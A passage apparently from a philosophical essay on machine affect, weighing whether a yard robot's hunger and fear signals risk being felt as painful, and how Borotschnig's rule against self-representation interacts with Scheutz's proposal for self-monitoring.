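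The dilemma is less severe for a controller as simple as the yard robot's. Scheutz expects machines with human-like minds to be aware of their affective states, but he does not think every machine with affect would be. The yard robot is also unlikely to cause anyone emotional pain. Its owner could use its hunger and fear for control and accept a small, unknown risk that the robot feels them as painful.

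To reduce that risk, she might want to keep the robot from being afraid for long. Scheutz suggests that a machine could monitor itself and intervene before a bad state develops, as an operating system can suspend programs when it detects that it is becoming unstable. But a robot that monitored its own fear and acted on the result would be representing its own states, which R2 forbids. The safeguard would remove one of Borotschnig's reasons for thinking that the robot has no awareness to protect. His rules let a controller send out records of its internal states as long as nothing comes back in, so the owner could watch the fear signal herself and take down the sheet.
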